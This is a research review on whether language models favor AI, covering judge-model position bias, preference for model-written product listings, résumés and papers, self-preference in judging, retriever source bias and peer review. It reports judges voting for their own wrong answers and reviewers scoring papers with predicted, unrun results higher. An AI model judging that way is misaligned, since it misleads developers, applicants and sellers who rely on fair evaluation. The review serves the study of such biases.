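# Do language models favor AI? Evidence from their judgments, ratings and advice

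## Four different tendencies and why they matter for advice

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on huge quantities of writing, much of it from the internet, until it can assign a sensible probability to each possible continuation of a passage. They then train it further on example answers and ratings of answers to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Chatbots take instructions in ordinary language, so people use them for much more than drafting. For example, people ask them which of two essays is better, whether to take a job, or what software to buy.

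Since about 2023, researchers have reported that language models' answers lean toward AI. Models have picked text from other models over text from people, rated their own answers highly, and put AI at the top of lists of things to study or invest in. These results come from different experiments on four different tendencies, and a model can show one without the others. None of the tendencies counts as a bias until someone has worked out what the right answer would have been.

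### Judges and advisors

A judge model is a language model that scores texts or chooses the better of two. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use judge models to rank competing systems and to select training examples for new ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented commercial deployments.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic formats for judging. In the pointwise format, the judge sees a question and one answer and returns a score, such as 4 out of 5. In the pairwise format, it sees two answers and picks the better one. A developer can add a rubric, a list of what each score means.

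Both formats suffer from position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. This includes scoring a single answer, because a judge that picks a score from a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues shuffled the order of a five-score rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position. On a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, leaned toward the first.

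For pairs there is a standard remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, show the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the same text wins both times, the verdict stands. If each text wins once, they record a tie. (Where the judge itself declares a tie in one order only, they keep the verdict from the other.)

Swapping the order of the two texts stops position bias from favoring either the human or the model-written text, but it doesn't recover the preferences that the bias hides. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases picks the model-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, the first-item choices add 40 percentage points to each text's share, and the remaining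 cases add 18 points to the model-written text's share. The experimenter therefore measures a 58% preference for the model-written text, although the model picked it in 90% of the choices that depended on content. Recording a tie when the winner changes with the order also hides preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of pairs changed winner in a panel of four families of freely downloadable models, so any real preference on those pairs was recorded as a tie.

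Newer judges are mostly less swayed by the order of the answers. Norman and his co-authors measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins strayed from one half in 21 judges, and the results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still scored 0.083, so a good reputation doesn't guarantee low bias. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another, either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest 0.041 in that study, yet *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical analysis of judge models, found that it strongly favored the second text when comparing summaries. Its answer depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

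A model acting as a judge chooses among texts it is given, but a model giving advice often supplies the options as well. A person who asks for five promising careers may never consider one that the model left out. David Deming, an economist at Harvard and co-author of a study that OpenAI published, told Marketplace (2025) that the biggest use of ChatGPT is "practical guidance", meaning advice and instructions tailored to the person asking. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of one million conversations were requests for a view on what to do next, a narrower category.

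### Four tendencies

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant to choose between two listings for the same washing machine, one written by the seller and the other by a chatbot. An assistant that keeps choosing the chatbot's listing shows a *preference for model-written text*. Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference with product listings and abstracts of scientific papers. They asked models to choose a product or a paper, without mentioning the quality of the writing. They also didn't tell the models who had written each text, so any effect had to come from the text's style and content.

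*Self-preference* is narrower: a model favors its own output over another author's output of equal quality. In hiring, for example, one applicant might polish a résumé with the same model that the employer uses for screening, a second might use a rival company's model, and a third might write without help. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) rightly separates the comparison of a model's own text with human text from the comparison with another model's text. If the screening model ranks the first applicant above the third, it may favor model-written prose from any source. Comparing the first applicant with the second is a better test of self-preference, but the employer's model might write better résumés. The own-model premium is how much more the screening model favors the first applicant's résumé than other judge models do.

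The third tendency concerns whether to trust a person or an algorithm. Suppose a homeowner has two estimates of a house's sale price, one from an estate agent and one from a pricing website, and asks a chatbot which to rely on. The algorithm in such a case need not be a language model, and the chatbot may see only two sets of numbers with different labels, with no prose to like or dislike. Behavioral scientists call it *algorithm aversion* when someone trusts an algorithm less than its record justifies compared with a person, and *algorithm appreciation* when someone trusts it more. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) repeated psychologists' experiments on people with language models as the subjects.

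Another tendency is *recommending AI* as a field, a product or a solution, as when a school-leaver asks a chatbot what to study and it puts artificial intelligence at the top of the list. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) use "AI prominence" to mean how often and how high AI appears in such lists. They distinguish this from pro-AI bias, which the list alone cannot establish.

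The four tendencies need not share a single cause. A model that prefers smooth prose will choose a chatbot's washing-machine listing over the seller's, but it will also choose a rival model's text over its own if the rival's is smoother. Xu, Li and Jiang found something close to this in GPT-4o, which strongly favored its own résumés over human ones but showed no consistent preference between its own and those of other models. Conversely, a model could prefer its own text to every other model's and still rank a good human writer above all of them. A preference for chatbot prose is also separate from a preference for AI as a subject. A model that likes chatbot prose could favor a chatbot's brochure for a nursing course, and a model that recommends a degree in artificial intelligence is recommending something that human lecturers teach. Recommending that degree to a teenager also doesn't show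 whether the model would believe the estate agent or the website.

Even for one tendency, results can depend on how the question is asked. Bo and colleagues found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but the same models leaned toward the algorithm when they saw both track records and had to bet. If results can vary this much within the topic of trust in algorithms, a result about résumés is weak evidence about career advice. The tendencies could still share a cause, such as training text full of enthusiasm for AI. Experiments that measure several of them in the same models could test this.

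### When a preference is a bias

A judge that often picks its own answers over a rival's may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining self-preference bias as the rate at which the judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which they are better. Suppose a judge picks its own answers on 80 of 100 questions. Its bias is zero if an answer key shows that its answers were better on 80 of the 100, but 30 percentage points if they were better on only 50.

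The zero deserves some suspicion as well. One judge might reach it by picking exactly the 80 answers that were better. Another might pay no attention to quality and choose its own answer 80% of the time on every kind of question. It would then pick itself on 64 of the 80 questions where it was better and on 16 of the 20 where it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues split the total into two parts that make this visible:

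bias = (share of questions where its answer is worse × rate at which it picks that answer anyway) − (share where its answer is better × rate at which it passes that answer over)

For the careless judge this gives 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2, which is again zero, because sixteen wrong votes for itself cancel sixteen wrong votes against itself. Chen and colleagues therefore look separately at the questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and call a vote for itself there harmful self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell good solutions from bad, so Roytburg and colleagues also check whether it votes just as often for another model's wrong answer.

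A preference counts as a bias only relative to a benchmark, and the available benchmarks vary considerably in quality. The clearest benchmark is a set of correct answers, which Chen and colleagues get by using mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks where the code either passes the tests or doesn't. Most questions people ask an advisor can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

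Where there is no objective measure of quality, researchers often use human choices as the comparison. Laurito and colleagues had research assistants choose between the same texts without knowing who wrote them, and they attribute bias to a model only where it picked model-written text more often than these people did. This removes the simplest objection, that the model-written text was plainly better. It doesn't prove that the people were right, and the researchers acknowledge that models might be unusually good at choosing products. People also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had two trained annotators compare answers blind, and the annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs.

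Some advice about jobs and courses can be checked against official records. Trabelsi and colleagues compare salary estimates with wage figures in US Department of Labor files, and estimates of how many students complete a program with federal education statistics. They then test whether the errors favor AI over closely matched alternatives. But no record shows how often AI should appear in a list of five good careers, so they report their recommendation counts only as a measure of prominence. Other work on the subject could do the same.

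A known track record serves the same purpose for trust in algorithms. Bo and colleagues showed each model ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. They made one source 90% accurate and the other 50%, so the more accurate source was the right one to bet on. When the models rated trustworthiness, they had no performance information, so those ratings can show which source a model rates higher but not whether it trusts either one too much.

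### Adoption, augmentation and delegation

"Use AI" can mean adoption, augmentation or delegation. A bank that buys software to transcribe its phone calls has adopted AI without changing who makes decisions about its customers. In augmentation, AI helps a person who still makes the decision, as when a model summarizes each loan application and flags missing documents before a loan officer approves or refuses it. In delegation, the system approves or refuses the application without a person deciding.

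*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, stresses that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. An older scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, summarized in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), helps show how much is being delegated. It divides automation into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. A bank could fully automate the first two and still leave every choice to its staff.

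People seem to care about this distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. When answering in their own words, respondents often favored letting the agent do much of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final say.

In practice, it can be hard to separate advising from deciding. *Behavioural feasible set (2026)*, an analysis of AI in management decisions, uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager still formally approves every decision. Usage statistics don't show clearly who is deciding either. Anthropic's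 *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that conversations in which users hand over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, but handing over a task often doesn't mean handing over a decision. Someone who has Claude write a whole program may still choose whether to run it.

The same caution applies to advice. A chatbot's recommendation that the bank use AI could refer to the transcription software, the summaries or the automatic refusals, and only the automatic refusals take a decision away from a person.

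Much of this research stems from the worry that advisors that favor AI could speed up the transfer of decisions away from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden seizure of power, as institutions replace human work and judgment with more competitive AI. Advice from language models could contribute to this. Thousands of managers who are unsure whether to automate a decision can now ask the same model. If that model overrates AI options, managers would hand decisions to machines sooner and more often than the evidence warrants, and each would see only one reasonable-looking recommendation.

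## Blind choices between human-written and model-written text

The simplest test for a preference for model-written text is a blind choice between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. Laurito and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of text. They published the full version of their study in the journal PNAS in 2025, and several later studies build on it or reuse its data.

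### Products, papers and films

The researchers collected 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote competing versions. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so they are several generations old.

The writing models had different material to work from in each case. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's listing to a list of features. The writing model got that list and the product's title, so it had the seller's facts but not the wording. For the papers, it got the full text minus the abstract. The researchers asked for a matching word count because the models' abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the originals. For the films, it got only the title and the year and had to write from memory. This makes the film pairs the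 least well matched, since a model could include a plot point that Wikipedia left out, or invent one.

The same five models then compared pairs of texts about the same item and had to recommend a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase. Every pair appeared in both orders. The percentages exclude answers in which a model made no clear choice.

For the human comparison, the team recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board. Six worked on each set of texts, and they saw only the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

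| Writer of the model version | Item | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people was widest for GPT-4's product descriptions. The five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time, while people mostly preferred the seller's own listing. People, like the models, preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human-written ones, so the gap was smaller, at 17 percentage points for abstracts and 12 for film summaries. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries, so looking only at the product descriptions would lead readers to overestimate the effect.

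The models might have preferred the AI-written descriptions because they were more promotional. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues noted that their first prompt produced overstated descriptions, so they also tried one that didn't ask for an attractive text. The change made little difference to how often most models chose GPT-4's listings. GPT-4 picked them 87% of the time instead of 88%, and Mixtral 8x22B 96% instead of 95%, though Llama 3 70B dropped from 89% to 79%.

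### What the human comparison can establish

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether this is a bias at all. Yu argued that the models may have been reacting to style rather than to AI authorship, and added that models write fluently and concisely, while human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. If models have learned what effective communication looks like, their choices could reflect good judgment.

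Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product listings and that academics put real effort into abstracts. They had also recruited the human judges to catch differences in quality. They agreed that style could trigger the preference, but argued that a pleasant style is poor evidence that a product is good.

The reply is convincing on style. A seller who writes without a chatbot loses the sale whether the AI shopping assistant detects human authorship or just favors another kind of prose. The reply is only partly convincing on quality, because it treats the choices of six research assistants per set of texts as a measure of all the useful information a reader could draw from the prose. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary.

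Ties also complicate the comparison between people and models. People could say that they had no preference, but the models had to choose. The preprint's human percentages include the "no preference" answers in the total. In its raw counts for GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the model's version 114 times and the human version 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The model's version therefore got 46% of all answers but 53% of actual choices, which halves the gap with the models' 60% in the published study. If the published human figures use the same method, excluding ties would also shrink the smaller gaps in the table. The product gap would remain large, since excluding ties raises the preprint's human figure for GPT-4's listings only from 28% to 30%.

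A human baseline for one kind of text also doesn't carry over to another. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93% of comparisons but preferred it in 60%. They made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. A model that picked the AI answer 60% of the time on texts like these would show no bias by Laurito and colleagues' definition, because it would match people's choices.

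Another benchmark is an even split, which requires no human judges. Both listings describe the same product, so an assistant that judged only the product should pick each about half the time. The models picked the model-written listing 89% of the time, 39 points above this benchmark, and people picked it 36% of the time, 14 points below. The benchmark is too strict for real shopping, where listings describe different products and a careful description may indicate a careful seller. It is even stricter for abstracts, because an abstract's style is a sample of the paper's style.

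The product result counts as a bias by either benchmark. Whether the result for abstracts does too depends on which benchmark is right, and the preprint called that result inconclusive.

### A shared taste or a taste for their own prose

Because the same five models wrote the model texts and made the choices, the data can also show whether each model favors its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the experiment's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. The results for each kind of item form a grid of five writers by five choosers. Each cell gives the share of choices in which one model picked another model's text, or its own, over the human version.

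A high number in a cell can have several sources. The writer may produce text that every chooser favors, or the chooser may favor model-written text from any writer. Żatuchin therefore estimates the own-model premium separately from both:

share = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + own-model premium (only where writer and chooser are the same) + noise

In a complete grid, the premium equals the average of the five diagonal cells, where models judge themselves, minus the average of the other twenty. For products this is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

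To see whether such a number could arise by chance, Żatuchin reshuffled which chooser counted as "self" for each writer. Five models allow 120 arrangements, and for products, 29 of them gave a premium at least as large as the real one. For abstracts, the premium was slightly negative, at −0.010. For films, it was +0.054, which 8 of the 120 arrangements matched or exceeded. Across all three grids, the premium was +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The model that chose a writer's text most often was the writer itself in only 4 of 15 cases.

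This null result is informative because the test was fairly sensitive. In simulations, the combined data detected a true premium of 5 points in 97% of runs and one of 3.4 points in 80%, but the test could easily have missed a premium of 2 points. The film data alone would detect a 5-point premium only 42% of the time. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so any own-model premium is small compared with the preference that the models share.

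Żatuchin is right to treat the cell as the unit of evidence. Treating each choice as independent evidence would reverse the conclusion, because the pooled premium would then look highly significant. But on products and films, the cells vary about four to seven times as much as they would if the choices were independent. In one cell, for example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs of the same prompts, and the number of unusable answers rose from run to run.

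Position bias distorts single cells even more. Żatuchin recalculated 27 runs using only the items on which the model chose the same text in both orders, and one cell moved by 0.42. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, its choice depended on the order for 72% of the items, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. As a result, Llama seemed to rate its own text almost 20 points lower than the other models' text, but the difference nearly vanished once the order-dependent items were removed. Mixtral seemed to favor its own text by 12 points, and that difference also nearly vanished. These distortions canceled out across the four self-judging cells Żatuchin could check, but they make any single cell very weak evidence about one model's self-preference.

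Żatuchin, who declares a business interest, runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and sells the results. Whether one text can suit every model matters to such a company. The counts come from the original team's public files, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

An older grid of four models, by Tan and colleagues (2024), shows a premium of 0.148, which seems to conflict with these results. Those models answered questions after being given two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage tends to match what the model would have answered anyway, so agreement with the content could produce the same number as a preference for the prose. Żatuchin also found that models in that grid favored passages from other models in their family almost as much as their own. Laurito and colleagues' product and paper tests are a cleaner test of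 prose because the human and the model worked from the same facts.

Because the models have similar preferences, which chatbot writes a listing matters less to a seller than how often other models choose what it writes. All five models picked GPT-3.5's product descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, less often than they picked GPT-4's.

### Résumés

For their hiring study, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés from the site LiveCareer, written by job seekers before chatbots became common. They removed the summary paragraph from each résumé and had each of nine models write a replacement based on the rest. Each model then chose between its own paragraph and the original. It received only the two paragraphs, so differences in work history couldn't affect the choice.

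The study measures bias as the probability that a model chooses its own paragraph minus the probability that it chooses the human one. After the study controlled for quality, GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, so it chose its own paragraph about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. Mistral-7B had a bias of 28%, Llama 3.2 3B had 12%, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B had none.

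The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. One was a statistical adjustment for length, tone, grammar, overlap with the rest of the résumé and similar measurable features, which are poor stand-ins for quality. The human paragraphs ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models had to stay between 30 and 80. Some applicants also used the space to say what they wanted from a job instead of what they could offer. A sensible recruiter might prefer the model's version for reasons these measures don't capture.

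For the other control, 18 people from the survey site Prolific each compared 30 pairs blind. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own paragraphs even when these readers thought the human one was better. This is stronger evidence than the regression, because a difference in quality should have led the models to choose the human paragraph in those cases.

The results between models were mixed. With the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own paragraphs over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%. GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's paragraphs over its own, and Llama showed no clear preference. When the researchers used the human judgments as the standard instead, none of the three showed a significant bias toward itself. But that comparison was too small to establish much, and the interval for Llama against GPT-4o ran from −22% to 47%.

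Many applicants ask a chatbot to polish what they have written, so the team also had the models revise the original paragraphs without adding or removing any facts. GPT-4o's bias against the human version fell from 82% to about 49%, which suggests that part of the original effect came from rewriting the content. Llama, which had shown no preference between its own paragraphs and GPT-4o's, now favored its own by about 33%. The preference for model-written over human text remained in the new task, but the preferences between models changed. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models share a large preference for model-written text and have only a small or unstable extra preference for their own.

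Xu, Li and Jiang then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run they entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own, and the judge picked four of the ten entries. Entries with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gaps were largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

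These figures show how the preference affects a shortlist when candidates are otherwise equal, but they can't show how many real applicants lose interviews because of it. Real applicants differ in experience, employers have a job description, and a recruiter may read the résumés that the software ranks low. The simulation also included no summaries from rival models, so it can't show that an applicant gains by guessing which model the employer uses, since any good chatbot might have helped just as much.

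The team tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and consider only the quality of the content. This cut Llama's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek's from 72% to 60%. The second was to have each main judge vote with the two small Llama models, which cut the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three main judges.

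The vote is less impressive than it looks, because the two small models would halve any bias even if they flipped coins. Half the time they would agree and decide the outcome at random, and the other half they would split and leave the decision to the main judge. That would take GPT-4o from 82% to 41%. The actual reductions were somewhat larger, at 60% to 71%, but they don't show whether the panel also got worse at spotting good candidates, which an employer would want to know.

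### Search and retrieval

A text can also be passed over before any chatbot reads it. When a chatbot answers from the web or from a company's files, a separate program called a retriever first finds relevant passages. Modern retrievers turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Dai and colleagues had earlier found that retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning, an effect they named source bias.

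Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced that result with four retrievers and traced it to a stage of training. They used passages from two standard collections and rewrites of them by the model Llama 2. On a set of scientific claims, an early version of a retriever called Contriever favored human-written passages. It ranked the right human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the right model-written passage first for 22.7%. Developers usually go on to train a retriever on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search questions with matching passages. After that training, Contriever's preference reversed, with the human passage first for 24.0% of queries and the model-written passage first for 31.0%.

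After the same training, every retriever tested preferred model-written text, whereas the early versions had favored either human-written or model-written text, depending on the retriever and the collection. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn to reward surface features that happen to predict relevance in the training examples, and that these features favor model-written text. Developers could change a preference that comes from particular training data.

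A language model's preference for model-written text can weaken when it chooses which retrieved passages to use. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human-written passages that answered 2,000 factual questions. Both models rated the model-written passages higher for quality on a scale of 1 to 5. When they were asked how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5's preference became too small to distinguish from zero.

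The title of that study overstates the result for ratings. Llama 2 still scored model-written passages significantly higher on both sets of questions, and on one set the new instruction widened the gap from about 0.2 points to about 0.5. On that set, it rated its own passages with false answers above human passages with true ones. But the researchers found no general preference for a model's own text in the final step, when the models read two passages and wrote an answer.

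Style has less influence on a model's choice when the question is narrow and factual, such as "Which year did the bridge open?", because the model can look for a specific answer. Most requests for advice are more like "Which of these products should I buy?", so the reassuring result for GPT-3.5 applies to only a small part of what people ask chatbots.

Newer models also seem to agree on what web content to favor. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues, who derived rules for what Gemini, GPT and Claude favor when they draw on web content. The three models shared 79% to 84% of the rules.

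### Peer review and newer models

The blind product test included only old models. The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from scientific peer review. Conference reviewers score papers, and some conferences publish the reviews. Both authors and reviewers now use chatbots. But an apparent preference for model-written papers can arise without favoritism.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. It used word frequencies to detect text that a model had probably helped to write. At ICLR, one of the three, reviewers who used AI gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 0.38-point difference looks like favoritism toward AI-assisted papers.

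Most of the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Among nearly 11,000 papers with both kinds of review, it fell to 0.10 points, which could be chance. Reviewers who used AI were lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the weak papers were AI-assisted. Accepted papers showed no significant favoritism. A modest effect could remain for papers of middling quality, because one analysis still found some favoritism there and the same-paper comparison had only about 65 AI-assisted papers in each of the two middle bands.

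These people used AI but decided the final score themselves. When the team had GPT-4o write reviews alone, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found milder leniency in 18,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, where model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and human-written ones 4.13.

Leniency toward weak papers can narrow the gap between a good paper and a bad one, but it can't put the bad one ahead. It therefore doesn't explain what Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in the revised version of *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had two DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each one. Three models from 2026, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reviewed all the papers. Each gave the model-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. GPT-5.5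 scored the model-written paper higher in 47% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 19%, and the rest were tied.

The model-written papers contained no real experiments. To save money, the researchers had the writing system predict its results, and they capped each improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. The reviewers gave higher scores to papers with made-up findings, which makes it hard to argue that the model-written papers were better science. Neither these reviewers nor human ones could have checked the findings from the text.

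Li and colleagues compared these scores with human opinion by taking the 15 pairs in which the model's paper had the largest lead and showing them to people with graduate-level training in computer science, without saying who wrote each paper. Two readers judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (57%) and the model's in 10 (33%). The sample is small, and choosing the pairs with the largest leads exaggerates the disagreement, because extreme scores are partly luck. A random sample of the 100 pairs would have been a fairer test.

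The preference in this study may be partly for a positive tone. The three reviewers scored papers about risks, failures and limitations 0.3 to 0.5 points below papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. The model-written papers kept an upbeat tone even when they discussed such problems. When a model rewrote 40% of the human papers' text while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the study's acceptance threshold of 6.

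The DeepSeek reviewer scored papers written by DeepSeek models 0.17 points above the human-written papers, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5.5 and 0.14 for Gemini, so its preference for them wasn't unusually large.

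## Models judging their own answers

In the experiments described so far, a person had usually written at least one of the texts. Developers more often use judge models to compare answers from two models, one of which may be the judge. A judge that favors its own answers distorts rankings of AI systems and the choice of training examples for new ones. This bias doesn't directly steer anyone toward AI, because both answers come from models.

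The concern that judge models favor their own answers dates from 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described this "self-enhancement bias" in the paper that introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two widely used tests for comparing chatbots. They also found that judge models agreed well with people.

The simplest measure of self-preference, how often a judge picks its own answer, also reflects ability, because a better model should win more often. In the mathematics tests run by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of comparisons, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which solves far fewer of the problems, did so in under 2%. Across 11 judges, the correlation between answering correctly and picking one's own answer was between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on the subject, so ranking judges by how often they pick themselves is close to ranking them by ability.

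### Deserved and undeserved wins

Chen and colleagues gave all 11 judges the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and some short programming tasks. To check whether a vote was deserved, they looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

When the large judges chose their own answers on these questions, those answers were mostly correct. For Qwen2.5-72B, they were correct 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on factual questions and 85% in programming. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 84%, 41% and 49%.

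These averages make the large judges look better than they are, because most of the opponents were much smaller or older. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against GPT-4o's, only 45% of its votes for itself were justified on factual questions, and only 40% in programming. Companies make similarly close comparisons when they use a judge to choose between leading models.

When a large judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it usually still chose its own. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time in mathematics and about 74% of the time on factual questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers are wrong.

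The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, and the rate was 100% for five of them. Those five were weak models that presumably solved very few of the problems Qwen2.5-72B had missed, so each 100% may be based on only a few votes. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small.

### Favoritism or poor judgment

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it favors itself, or because the question is too hard for it to judge. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to tell these explanations apart.

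They start from the formula for bias given earlier, which they write as:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than the rival's. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better.

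Suppose that Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.8. Out of 100 questions, the judge's answer is worse on 40, and it wrongly picks its own answer on 16 of those. Its answer is better on the other 60, and it wrongly picks the other answer on 12 of those. The judge gets 28 of the 100 verdicts wrong, but the bias is only 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out.

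Because the errors can cancel out, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has its own answer to favor. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer with 60% probability and for the other model's wrong answer with 55%, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference.

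The researchers applied this control to 16 judges and nine datasets, reusing the designs of four earlier studies. Some tasks, such as translation and general requests, have no answer key. For these, they used data from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which relies on the majority verdict of three other models.

The results for factual multiple-choice questions show how much the control matters. The figures are average probabilities, and the third column is calculated from the other two.

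| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
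| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |

On average across the datasets, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The control removed nearly all of the self-preference in mathematics and about two thirds on a test of truthfulness. Judges were about equally unsure of their verdicts whether the wrong answer was their own or another model's, which fits the explanation that the questions were too hard for them.

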